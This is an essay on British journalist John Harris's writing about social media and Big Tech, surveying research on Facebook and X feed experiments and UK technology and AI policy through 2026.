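# John Harris on the power of technology companies and the case for regulating them

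## Who John Harris is and what the record of these views consists of

John Harris (born 1969) is a British journalist and author. He writes a weekly political column for the Guardian and presents its podcast *Politics Weekly UK*. He and the video journalist John Domokos created the paper's film series *Anywhere but Westminster*, which reports on politics from towns that national journalists seldom visit. Most of his work concerns British politics or pop music. He has also written about technology, including in a March 2018 column on algorithms that rate citizens and a 2019 essay on Facebook. The subject is something of a sideline for him, and neither his publisher's biography (John Murray Press, *John Harris*) nor his profile for a journalism award (European Press Prize, *John Harris*) mentions it.

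Readers of British discussions of social media can easily confuse him with Tristan Harris, an American who worked as a design ethicist at Google and later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group. Tristan Harris appeared before the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 22 May 2018 (*Oral evidence*, 2018), less than three months after John Harris's column on algorithms. A Sunday Times podcast, *Center for Human Technology’s Tristan Harris*, covers his departure from Google, his time at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab and the "attention economy", the business of competing for users' time. Tristan Harris speaks as a former industry insider, whereas John Harris came to the subject from political journalism.

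### Terms

*Big Tech* means the few very large companies that run the main digital platforms and cloud services. They include Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Microsoft. Prospect magazine names these five as the corporations that dominate the internet and the technology industry.

A *platform* is an online service, such as Facebook or X, where users post and the company decides what to show. Big Tech and the platforms only partly overlap. X is a platform, but its owner is not one of the five Big Tech companies, and much of what Amazon and Microsoft sell is computing capacity that the public never sees.

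A *ranking algorithm* is the software that chooses which posts a user sees and in what order. It typically estimates from past clicks, viewing and shares how likely the user is to respond to each available post, then puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top. The company chooses which responses count, so the order depends on a business decision as well as the user's habits.

### From the music press to politics

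Harris grew up in Wilmslow, south of Manchester, and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. He joined the music weekly *Melody Maker* in 1991, wrote for the *NME* from 1993 and became editor of the magazine *Select* in 1995, at the height of Britpop, the vogue for British guitar bands such as Blur and Oasis. His book *The Last Party* (2003) covers Britpop and the rise of Tony Blair. He began writing for the Guardian in the same year that he published *So Now Who Do We Vote For?*, about the 2005 general election.

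According to the European Press Prize, Harris's writing mixes commentary with reportage and tends to deal with the gap between politics and everyday life, and with the economic causes of the public's growing disconnection from politics. One of the articles the prize shortlisted, in 2017, had a headline saying that people with money voted to stay in the European Union and people without it voted to leave.

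In September 2016 Harris published an essay on the future of the left that shows how he works. *Common People* (2016), a hostile post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, quotes it at length. Harris had talked to two retired men outside a very large Tesco in Merthyr Tydfil, a town in south Wales that once depended on iron and coal. One of them told him that a man used to want to be "a working man" and did not want to be indoors stacking shelves. Harris thought the two men saw what had happened to the town as an offence to their basic values. He generalised from encounters like this one, claiming that temporary jobs and self-employment were dissolving the idea of "the worker" on which the left had always relied.

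This explanation of political anger starts from work and money and does not depend on social media. Harris was giving it well before his essay on Facebook, so readers can weigh his own earlier explanation against his later one when judging how much blame he can fairly put on the platforms.

### *Anywhere but Westminster*

The series began almost by accident in 2009, when the Guardian sent Harris and Domokos to film the annual party conferences, which British parties hold behind a security cordon. Domokos described its origins to Cranston in *The films that anticipated the Brexit vote*, an interview for the British Film Institute, which holds nine of the films in its national archive. He and Harris found the usual coverage of speeches and set-piece interviews dull, so they filmed the airless press room and the fringe meetings instead, then went outside the cordon to ask local people what they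 thought. After a couple of years they were also travelling at other times of the year. The series got its title in 2014, as the anti-EU party UKIP was rising. Domokos thought UKIP was benefiting from the same feeling of disconnection that he and Harris kept encountering.

Harris appears in the films less as a presenter than as a character who reacts to what happens. Domokos told Cranston that he and Harris try to set out without a script and don't hide the camera or their own biases. For their film before the 2016 EU referendum, they planned only the starting point, the south Wales valleys, and then crossed the country talking to as many people as they could. The film ended on a housing estate on the edge of Manchester, where the mood, in Domokos's view, foreshadowed the result.

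A year later, Harris and Domokos misjudged the general election of June 2017. When the exit poll came out, they were in a hotel in Walsall with plenty of footage of people criticising Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, and hardly any sign of the surge towards him that had just cost the Conservatives seats. The people they had filmed that day were mainly older and lived in places without a university. Domokos thought they had missed the surge because of "availability bias" in who agrees to talk to a camera, a bad choice of places, or bad luck. They drove to Birmingham that night and found young people on a night out who had all voted for Corbyn. By morning they had edited a film with one half about the Britain that lost and the other about the Britain that won.

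To their credit, the makers tell this story even though it reflects badly on them. But they made the referendum film and the Walsall footage in the same way, and they could not have known beforehand from the filming which would match the national vote.

The series has still won high praise. In The Orwell Foundation's *John Harris and John Domokos win The Orwell Prize for Journalism 2021* (2021), the chair of the judges, Carrie Gracie, commends the pair for listening hard to ordinary people and putting their stories at the centre. Another judge, Clive Myrie, singles out what the films revealed about inequality during the coronavirus pandemic. In The Orwell Foundation's *John Harris and John Domokos*, the makers describe their purpose as rejecting "the snobbish idea that some people are beyond the pale".

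### What street interviews can establish

Academics have criticised vox pops, the short street interviews used by broadcasters. Researchers at Cardiff University found them in more than a quarter of television news items about the 2026 Welsh election. According to *In defence of vox-pop journalism* (Chakelian, 2026), the researchers judged that such clips have "limited depth", miss the deeper reasons for people's views and use up airtime that could have gone to policy. Researchers writing for LSE (2019), who were holding long daily conversations about Brexit, had similarly complained that reporters collected soundbites on the high street, labelled the place "left behind" and moved on.

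Some of this criticism does not apply to Harris. The Cardiff study concerned election news, where a vox pop usually lasts a few seconds. Domokos himself says that street interviews on television are short, balanced sequences, whereas they made up the whole of the referendum film. The problem of selection is harder to escape, because even longer conversations include only the people who happen to be outside Tesco. The blog From Arse to Elbow makes this point, accusing Harris of substituting anecdote for sociology and of never managing to find a contented Labour voter. On Merthyr, the blog objects that shelf-stacking and factory drudgery were always more typical of working-class life than steel or coal. It gives no figures to support this, only the remark that Harris should know it from the biographies of musicians.

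The broader account in which such interviews tend to appear is also disputed. The Northern Exposure project at the University of Leeds, which Favell and Williams discuss, set out in 2019 to question the idea that the Brexit vote was a revolt by "left-behind" working-class people in the post-industrial north of England.

Chakelian, a journalist at the New Statesman, defends street interviews on the modest grounds that most people think about politics only now and then, so a snapshot represents them fairly. Chakelian adds that the interviews turn up people whose mix of views doesn't fit pollsters' categories, such as the voter torn between Reform, on the populist right, and the Greens. That seems about right. Such interviews are good at showing that a view exists and how someone who holds it expresses it, but poor at showing how common it is.

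They are weaker still on causes, which matters especially when the subject is technology. A woman in Walsall can tell a reporter that Facebook makes her angry, or that she has fallen out with her brother over something he shared, but she cannot say what the ranking algorithm did. Neither she nor the reporter sees the posts it left out or knows how she would have felt with a different selection. Answering such questions takes company data, or experiments that compare people who use a service with similar people who do not.

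### The columns as evidence

An opinion column makes an argument to general readers at a particular time. The writer has a fixed length and a weekly deadline, usually starts from something in the news, and has room for one main point. Readers don't expect a column to define its terms as a statute would, estimate what its proposals would cost, or say which regulator should enforce them. A column is good evidence of what the writer thought worth arguing that week, but neither a single column nor a collection written over several years is a policy programme.

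Columnists don't write everything printed around their columns. From Arse to Elbow noticed a small example in the 2016 essay. Harris named three challenges for the left: the fading of traditional work, a new right-wing opposition to globalisation, and the fragmentation of politics. The summary by the Guardian's editors left out fragmentation and listed globalisation itself as a threat, along with populist nationalism and the decline of work.

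The same essay contains an early statement about technology. Harris expected that "a drastic new age of automation" might soon follow the spread of insecure work. He also complained that supposedly radical people too often blame deep technological change on greedy capitalists and right-wing politicians, and demand its reversal. From Arse to Elbow calls this complaint a smear and points out that Harris cites no examples. The objection is fair, but the passage still shows that in 2016 Harris accepted technological change and wanted politics to adapt to it. It doesn't show what he thought about regulation, since a person can welcome a technology and still want strict rules for the companies that sell it.

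Harris is more worried in his March 2018 column. IAPP's *Op-Ed*, a short notice from a trade body for privacy professionals, presents the column as a discussion of whether "social credit" might spread beyond China. Social credit was a Chinese plan to rate individuals using large amounts of data about them. As Harris described it, the ratings would decide people's access to everything "from travel to jobs", online behaviour would be a big part of what the authorities monitored, and algorithms would be "key to everything". He added that there were doubts whether such an ambitious scheme would ever be fully carried out. These algorithms score people for a government, whereas a ranking algorithm scores posts for a company. Both depend on personal data, and it is unclear how either produces its scores, but an argument against social credit does not automatically apply to ranking algorithms.

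This account relies on other people's reports of Harris's columns and on his work outside the Guardian, not on the columns themselves. His quoted words are reliable, but it is much less certain how he qualified them, what he concluded and whether he later changed his mind. People who quote a columnist also tend to pick the sharpest sentence. A lack of reports on a subject does not mean he has no views on it. For instance, no independent report of his views on the British government's AI policy has come to light.

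### Interviews and broadcasts

Harris's appearances elsewhere add little to the record of his views on technology companies. In May 2020 he was a guest on a podcast from Compass, a campaign group on the British left. The description by Real Agenda Radio (2020) lists lockdown, jobs, home life and how people from different walks of life were experiencing the crisis as topics, but does not mention technology.

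A more likely source is *The Tyranny of Story*, a BBC Radio 4 series on the power of narrative that Harris presented in the summer of 2018, a few months after the column on algorithms. According to the programme description, BBC's *The Tyranny of Story*, stories shape religion, science, business and politics, and recent political events had shown how powerful they can be. The guests on the first episode included Drew Westen, a psychologist who wrote *The Political Brain*, and Ed Woodcock of the creative agency Aesop, according to Experientia's *The tyranny of story*. The published descriptions do not mention platforms or the companies behind them, though a 2018 series on political persuasion may well have touched on Facebook.

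The most recent long interview, with the writer and DJ Dave Haslam in Manchester in April 2025, is about Harris's memoir *Maybe I'm Amazed* (2025), which tells how his autistic son James found a way into the world through music. Technology comes up only in passing, as part of family life. After the diagnosis, without even a pamphlet from public services, Harris searched Google constantly and found that it "takes you to the worst possible explanation for everything". James had learned to use an iPod at about two and chose the Beatles, then Mott the Hoople, the Clash and Kraftwerk, which began what Harris describes as an amazing point of connection between them. At three, James taught himself to spell on a toy laptop from a charity shop.

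## Social media, private life and democracy

Most of what other people report about Harris's views on technology comes from two of his Guardian pieces. "The tyranny of algorithms is part of our lives" (March 2018) discusses China's social credit plan, and "Death of the private self" (January 2019) looks back on fifteen years of Facebook.

According to the headline of the 2018 column, the tyranny already affects the paper's own readers. The passage about China that IAPP quotes does not go that far. An editor may have written the headline, so it is weak evidence that Harris thought algorithms already tyrannised people in Britain.

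No scholar seems to have discussed the Facebook essay, but students at Baruch College in New York wrote about it for a class. In *Facebook and my personal experience on social media*, one student takes Harris to be arguing that Facebook wears down the barrier between public and private life, and quotes his phrase about the company's "insatiable appetite for personal data". The word "barrier" may be the teacher's, since *Blog 1 Re-upload* answers a numbered question that uses it.

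According to the students, much of Harris's essay concerns how people present themselves. He begins with Facebook's early days among college students, who worried about choosing the right profile picture and changing it often enough. *Blog Post 1* says he thinks people work "desperately hard" on their outward appearance and sometimes end up putting on a performance and telling fibs. His evidence includes a 2016 survey of 2,000 people in the UK by the market research firm Custard. Only 18% said their Facebook profile represented them accurately, 31% said it showed their life "without the boring bits", and 14% said it made them look much more socially active than they were. He also cites a finding that nearly 30% of women had lied about doing something when they were at home alone.

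These figures don't fit an argument about lost privacy very well. Someone who sits at home and posts about an invented night out has kept the real evening private. The figures do suggest that people feel pressure to perform, but people also performed for neighbours and colleagues before 2004, and it is hard to tell from one survey how much Facebook added to that pressure. *Blog Post 1*, by a student, calls the essay one-sided because Harris leaves out the benefits of Facebook and ignores other sites. The complaint seems reasonable, although the post's example of a benefit is LinkedIn, which it wrongly says Facebook owns.

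### What privacy means here

Danah Boyd, Michael Wesch and other scholars described the same worry more precisely as "context collapse", meaning that social networks dissolve the boundaries between the groups in a person's life. *From context collapse to content collapse* explains that people used to speak differently to relatives, friends and colleagues, and changed their tone and even their appearance to suit each group. A Facebook post can reach all of them at once. This could explain Harris's survey figures without assuming much dishonesty among users, because someone whose boss and grandmother will both see a post has good reason to leave things out.

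Context collapse concerns what other people see, which is separate from what the company collects. The Point's *Social Filter* uses four categories from Martha Nussbaum and Saul Levmore, the editors of a book on online privacy: seclusion (being out of others' sight), intimacy (choosing whom to tell), secrecy (keeping information hidden) and autonomy (making one's own private choices). It finds Facebook increasingly willing to give users control over the first three. But a user can hide a photograph from every colleague and still leave the company with a record of it. When Harris writes of an appetite for personal data, he is criticizing the company, and better privacy settings would not address that criticism.

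*Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026) draws on Sarah Igo's history of privacy in America to dispute another idea suggested by the title "Death of the private self", that privacy has steadily declined since some earlier age. Well into the twentieth century, American criminal law regulated what consenting adults did in bed. Since then, privacy has grown in some parts of life and shrunk in others, with no consistent principle behind the changes.

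### Three claims about social media

Critics say that social media erodes privacy, captures attention and damages democracy. Harris's readers clearly report him making the claim about privacy. He comes close to the claim about attention when he describes users fussing over their profiles, though spending effort on a profile is different from losing hours to a feed. Nobody describing the two pieces reports him arguing that Facebook decides elections or sets voters against one another. The political fear in the 2018 column is about governments using data to control their citizens.

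Other journalists were making the claim about democracy at the time. Later in March 2018, Andrew Rawnsley wrote in the Observer, then the Guardian's sister paper, that the internet had helped extreme and polarising politics prevail over considered politics. *The Public Sphere* (2018), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, quotes this and calls it nonsense. Harris may have agreed with Rawnsley, but the fact that they wrote for the same newspaper group is not evidence that he did.

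### How advertising rewards data and time

All three claims start from how Facebook makes money. The site is free to use, and Facebook charges advertisers to reach its users. A user who stays for forty minutes instead of twenty scrolls past roughly twice as many advertisements, so Facebook earns more the longer people stay.

Data about users let a platform charge more for each advertisement. A firm that sells prams will pay more to reach expectant parents than to reach everybody, and the platform can identify likely ones from what they have looked at, liked and bought. The same data improve the ranking algorithm's estimates, so people spend more time on the platform, which then collects more data about them.

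*The Public Sphere* points out that newspapers also gather an audience to sell advertising, and that tabloid editors learned long ago that incendiary stories attract more readers. The post is also sceptical about political targeting, predicting that a campaign would send about a dozen versions of a message, sorted by traits such as age, income and housing, rather than millions. Still, a platform records what each person does and arranges a different page for each of them, whereas a printed newspaper has the same front page for everyone and its editor doesn't know which stories each reader lingered over.

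Ranking posts by engagement (clicks, comments, shares and viewing time) could favour divisive ones without anyone intending it. Suppose an algorithm has to choose between showing a user a post about new library opening hours and one mocking supporters of a rival party. It estimates a 1% chance that the user will comment on the library post and a 5% chance that they will comment on the insult. If comments count for most in the score, the algorithm shows the insult. An angry comment counts as much as a delighted one. The replies then raise the estimate for the next user, and people who post for a living notice which posts do well.

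Research supports much of this. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite studies in which sensational, moralising, toxic and hostile posts attracted more engagement. The evidence on toxic posts includes a field experiment, so it is more than a correlation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed showed political activists' posts 27% more often and news organisations' posts 58% less often. It also showed entertainment posts about a fifth more often, so politics was not the only content it promoted.

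### Paying people to leave

*Affective polarisation* is dislike of people who support the opposing political side, rather than disagreement over policy. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The score is the gap between the two ratings, so someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 scores 55. Stray and colleagues put the average rise in the United States at about 0.6 points a year over the last four decades, so the rise began long before Facebook.

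Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,844 Facebook users how much money they would want for giving up the site for four weeks, then had a random subset do so (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Those who left spent less time online and more time both with family and friends and watching television alone. They became less polarised and felt better, but knew less about the news. After the experiment they continued to use Facebook less and valued it less.

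That lower value is some of the better evidence for the claim about attention. If people want a site less once they have been without it, part of their earlier use was probably habit. The experiment doesn't show that Facebook had damaged anyone's ability to concentrate, and participants spent some of the time it freed on another screen.

Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger version, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on that platform. They offered $150 to a random 27% for staying off it for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for staying off for one. This time, leaving had close to zero effect on affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, voter turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy.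 It did reduce political participation, mainly online.

Gentzkow, who worked on both studies, offers an explanation in *Facebook went away. Political divides didn’t budge*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. He suggests that people may already be so aware of politics in a presidential year that Facebook adds little. This is plausible, but comparing two elections can't confirm it, especially when the second took place during a pandemic.

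The improvement in people's mood from deactivating their accounts in 2020 was also small. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025) found that deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. A gain of 0.06 would move someone in the middle past about two people in every hundred.

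Meta researchers took part in the 2020 study, which may make some readers suspicious. But the academics had the final say over the analysis plan and took no money for the work, and Meta had no right to block publication. A more serious limit is that participants chose to take part. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 0.2% ended up in the main sample. The study can't show how giving up Facebook would affect people who wouldn't do it for $150, and they may be the people Facebook affects most.

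### Changing the feed

Other researchers kept people on the platforms and changed what they saw. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' ranked feeds with posts in date order. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* sets out the reasoning that if the algorithm polarises people, a chronological feed should polarise them less. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues list similar null results from experiments that removed reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements.

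Most of these results appeared in 2023 and seemed favourable to Meta. Gauthier and colleagues have since found that turning a feed algorithm on can shift people's views, even though turning it off hardly does. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of the platform to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed hardly changed their views, as in the Facebook research. But among the roughly 1,200 participants who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm engaged more with X (by 0.14 standard deviations) and moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events (by 0.12). They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

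They also began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm off does so little because people still see the accounts it introduced them to. People who choose a chronological feed may be unusual in other ways, so the explanation isn't certain. If it is right, the 2020 experiment, which measured the effect of turning an algorithm off, is a poor guide to what the algorithm did when it was first turned on.

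Neither switch changed affective polarisation. Users of X moved to the right but did not come to dislike their opponents more. Critics who care about democracy should probably worry about this shift in opinion at least as much as about anger, because it means how a company chooses to rank posts can change people's views on a criminal investigation or a foreign war.

Ranking can change affective polarisation when researchers design it for that purpose. Stray and colleagues report that Piccardi and colleagues cut the thermometer gap by 2.1 points in a ten-day experiment, published in 2025, by moving hostile partisan posts down in feeds on X. Stray and colleagues then ran a longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension either left each person's feed unchanged or applied one of five new rankings. One raised posts that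 showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another also pushed down insults and outrage. A third added stories from 95 credible news sources of varied politics. A fourth added posts that defied political stereotypes, and the fifth added posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value.

Across all five rankings, the thermometer gap fell by 1.5 points, equal to about two and a half years of the American increase. On the broader index the researchers had chosen in advance, which also covered friendship with the other side's supporters, the fall was 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle past about one in a hundred people. Only adding news (0.044) and raising constructive posts while lowering toxic ones (0.042) had statistically significant effects individually. Neither support for political violence nor empathy for opponents changed, and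 users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

More surprisingly, the less divisive feed increased daily use of X by 0.32 minutes, though it reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2. If each platform's ranking already maximised the time people spent there, any other ranking should have reduced it. At least for people using X on a computer, a less divisive feed and a profitable one may be compatible. That weakens the argument that advertising forces platforms to divide people, and makes it harder for a company to claim it has no choice.

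### Small effects and whole societies

Defenders of the platforms have a strong case based on these numbers. Six weeks away from Facebook in 2020 had no measurable effect on polarisation, and six months of ranking designed to reduce it had very little. *The Public Sphere* blames Brexit on decades of campaigning by the British press, and attributes Trump's success more to cable channels such as Fox than to Facebook. In his own reporting from Merthyr, Harris had found reasons for anger in work and money.

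Critics reply that short experiments on individuals cannot detect a change to a whole society. A person who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it, reads newspapers whose editors watch it and votes for politicians who campaign on it. If social media has changed how all these people behave, it has affected both those who left and those who stayed, and comparing the two groups will miss the change. Allcott and colleagues accept the point in their 2020 election study, noting that removing Facebook altogether could alter how people get information and what the media cover. Stray and colleagues expect that polarisation would fall by more than it did in their experiment if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone, partly because politicians and journalists would start writing different posts. Their extension also didn't work on phones, where most people use social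 media.

This reply is right about the experiments, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. The effect on a whole society might be large, or as small as the effect on individuals. A New Statesman diary column from June 2026 shows how hard it is to tell. The columnist counts seven prime ministers since the first iPhone in 2007, compared with three in the same number of years before it, and blames "attack-dog social media" for part of the difference. The count is correct, but the later period also included a financial crisis, the Brexit referendum and a pandemic.

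Comparing places that gained internet access or social media at different times is more promising, because whole communities change together. Gauthier and colleagues call the evidence of harm from internet access and social media substantial, though their own experiment found no effect on affective polarisation. But places that went online early may differ from the rest in other ways, which weakens these comparisons.

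It is also unclear how far these results apply to Harris's readers. All the main experiments described here took place in the United States, where nearly everyone can say which of two parties is the other side. A British voter torn between Reform and the Greens would have trouble deciding which party to rate as the other side on the thermometer.

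## The power of technology companies and how Britain should govern AI

### Harris on automation

Harris has argued that governments should help people cope with automation rather than try to slow it down. *John Harris' little misunderstanding*, a reply from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes his column on a book about automation by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey. Drawing on the book, Harris suggested that populist politicians might try to slow automation to protect their supporters. He thought this would threaten things that "will surely be to everyone's benefit" in the long run, as mass electricity and the internal combustion engine were after the upheavals of the industrial revolution. Instead, he wanted housebuilding, huge changes to education, and either a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or a system of basic social rights.

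The Adam Smith Institute found surprisingly little to dispute in Harris's argument. It objected that trade is also a technology, since exporting corn and importing cars is like having a machine that turns corn into cars. But it agreed that governments should let the changes happen and deal with the bad results afterwards, though it pointed to the existing welfare state where Harris wanted new programmes.

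CEPR, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, attacked another Harris column for blaming technology at all. Harris had asked why businesses that can hire temporary staff "at the touch of a button" would make agreements lasting years. CEPR replied that employers could dictate terms because the government's austerity policy had weakened the labour market. It also cited OECD figures showing almost no growth in British productivity between 2007 and 2014. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have risen. This is good evidence that mass automation wasn't happening in those years, but it works less well against Harris's narrower point, because scheduling software can pass the risk of a quiet week from the employer to the worker without raising output.

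Both columns are about jobs. Harris has clearly criticised Big Tech elsewhere, including in his 2019 essay on Facebook and its pursuit of personal data. But no known independent account describes how he would regulate these companies or what he thinks of the Starmer and Burnham governments' AI policies. The essay answers neither question, since a critic of Facebook could favour anything from stricter privacy rules to breaking up the company.

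### How market power becomes political power

A company can gain political influence simply because many people depend on it. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* attributes the dominance of Google, Meta and Microsoft to the data, computing infrastructure and money they used to edge out or buy competitors. These assets now give them an advantage in AI. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30–40% of what customers spent on cloud infrastructure. A minister who wants to tax or fine either company has to consider how many hospitals, banks and government departments run on its servers.

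Governments also come to rely on particular suppliers. NHS England has a seven-year, £330 million contract with a group led by Palantir, an American data analysis company, for software that connects hospitals' data. According to the New Statesman (2025), Andrew Marr regards medical records as the data US technology companies want most, and the magazine complains that Britain is paying to give them to one of those companies. An article in UnHerd wrongly says that the money comes from Palantir's co-founder, Peter Thiel. Saying that Britain is giving the records away is also too strong, because the contract leaves the NHS in control of the data. The bigger risk is probably that replacing the software after several years would be so slow and expensive that Palantir could charge almost whatever it liked.

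UnHerd counts 28 meetings between Peter Kyle, technology secretary from July 2024 to September 2025, and lobbyists from Apple, Google, Amazon and Meta. William Cullerne Bown notes in *Into the kill zone* that the business secretary made the head of Microsoft UK chair of the government's Industrial Strategy Advisory Council in October 2024, three months after Labour took office. Kyle took on the accusation that he was "too close to big tech" in *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, just after telling his audience that officials had expected the GOV.UK app to take three years and that his department had begun releasing it within one. The meetings show that these companies had access to Kyle, not that they influenced him, and a technology secretary who avoided the largest technology companies would be doing the job badly. A count of his meetings with small firms, trade unions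 and campaigners in the same months would be more telling.

Political donations matter more in the United States, where Elon Musk, owner of X, spent over $250 million on the 2024 elections. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* describes a nearly religious belief in Silicon Valley that AI is good and government regulation evil. That description is a caricature, but some version of the belief would help explain the spending. In Britain, funding for policy advice is the clearer example of technology money in politics. Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, is the biggest funder of the Tony Blair Institute, and UnHerd repeats reports that Starmer left much of his policy detail to the institute's researchers.

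Owning a platform gives a company, or one man, some control over what voters read. Anneliese Dodds (2026), a Labour MP and former minister, warned in a lecture of "a melding of the economic and the political power of big tech". Dodds quoted the columnist Rafael Behr on how Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform, had been building up power online while Labour rearranged its ministers. The experiment on X, in which turning on the algorithm moved people's opinions to the right, gives Dodds's warning some support, though it can't show that anyone at X intended the effect. Dodds ended the lecture by offering a choice between social democracy and "the bros". Cullerne Bown didn't expect Labour to choose soon, because Starmer's government was made up of people who disagreed about Big Tech.

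### From the Online Safety Act to the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Labour inherited the Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in October 2023 under the Conservatives. It requires online services to tackle illegal content and content harmful to children. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Parliament wrote the law mainly for platforms and search engines, so it is no substitute for a law on AI.

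The Adam Smith Institute had opposed the government's earlier proposals for such a law, arguing in *Internet red tape strangles free speech & the economy* that platforms would censor large amounts of speech if the law made them liable for what their users said. The act's duties mostly concern the systems a company uses to find and handle harmful material, so it doesn't make a platform liable for every post. But the concern remains, because a company risks a large fine for leaving too much up and far less for taking too much down.

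Kyle's approach as technology secretary was conciliatory. In a Times interview quoted in the blog post Velcro City's *let's just act with a bit of [a] sense of humility*, he said that some companies were "outspending our entire British state when it comes to investment in innovation". He called for "humility" and the kind of "statecraft" that governments use with other states. He was right about the spending, since Alphabet spent about $49 billion on research and development in 2024, whereas the British government's research budget is about £20 billion a year. Velcro City calls the remarks a capitulation. They leave out the important fact that a state can tax, fine and prohibit, which a company can't do however much it spends. In December 2024, according to Cullerne Bown, Kyle told MPs that Labour would be as hands-off about regulating AI as the previous government.

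The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* followed in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for the government, which agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations. They aimed to expand computing capacity and the use of AI in the economy and public services. The plan recommended increasing publicly owned computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating "AI growth zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity connections faster. It therefore combined some public ownership with an invitation to private investors, most of whom were likely to be American.

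In *Labour's AI Action Plan*, McQuillan (2025) called the plan a gift to the far right because it substituted a fixation on growth through AI for real change. He also argued that AI was doing clear social and environmental harm, and proposed "decomputing", a deliberate retreat from large-scale computing. His prediction that the far right would benefit is hard to test because Reform was already rising for other reasons.

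### Copyright and the digital services tax

AI companies train their models on enormous quantities of text, music and pictures, much of it under copyright. In a consultation that began in December 2024, the government favoured letting them use such material unless the copyright holder opted out. Musicians objected that companies should have to ask permission, which would be easier than making songwriters find and refuse each company. Burley writes in the Spectator that Kyle had alienated Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush, among others. Parliament passed a data law in June 2025 without settling the question.

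Burley also thought Labour had sided with the White House on AI, online safety and the digital services tax to secure a trade agreement with Donald Trump. The tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, and it raised about £800 million in 2024–25. When Britain and the United States announced their trade deal in May 2025, the British government said the tax was unchanged. The Online Safety Act also survived, and its main child-safety duties took effect that July. Ministers therefore did not make the concessions Burley expected on these two policies, though fear of Washington may still have discouraged them from going further.

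### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Keir Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026, and Andy Burnham succeeded him as prime minister that summer. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) expected Burnham to say less about technology than Starmer had. Members of Burnham's team told the Financial Times that "unfettered tech boosterism is a vote loser". By September, Burnham was promising to seek a global agreement on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026) reported him saying that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI.

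On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the MPs who chair other committees. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes his warning that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". He proposed a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host the G20 summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four aims:

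- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the help of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with independent evaluations. The announcement includes no penalty for companies that decline and no AI bill.

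Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that when MPs asked about a bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for a comprehensive AI law, with duties that increase with the risk a system poses. The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators. It has set no timetable for a bill.

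The government does plan to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and water, and would extend to data centres. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham mentioned a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions when he presented the bill, and thought AI tools had probably enabled it. But the bill does not yet cover government services, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should. Burnham accepted that the bill doesn't fully deal with AI.

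There is a sensible case for seeking international agreement first. American companies develop many of the systems that worry Burnham, and a British law could not stop one of them from training a dangerous model in California. A company is also more likely to follow one set of rules than twenty. But the United States and China both belong to the G20 and either could refuse to agree, and the summit is almost a year away. Burnham conceded that governments might need safeguards sooner, and Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Burnham's timetable could change dramatically. Britain didn't wait for a treaty before passing the Online Safety Act. Parliament could now pass a short bill requiring companies that sell advanced AI in Britain to report serious incidents, and this would not interfere with the compact.

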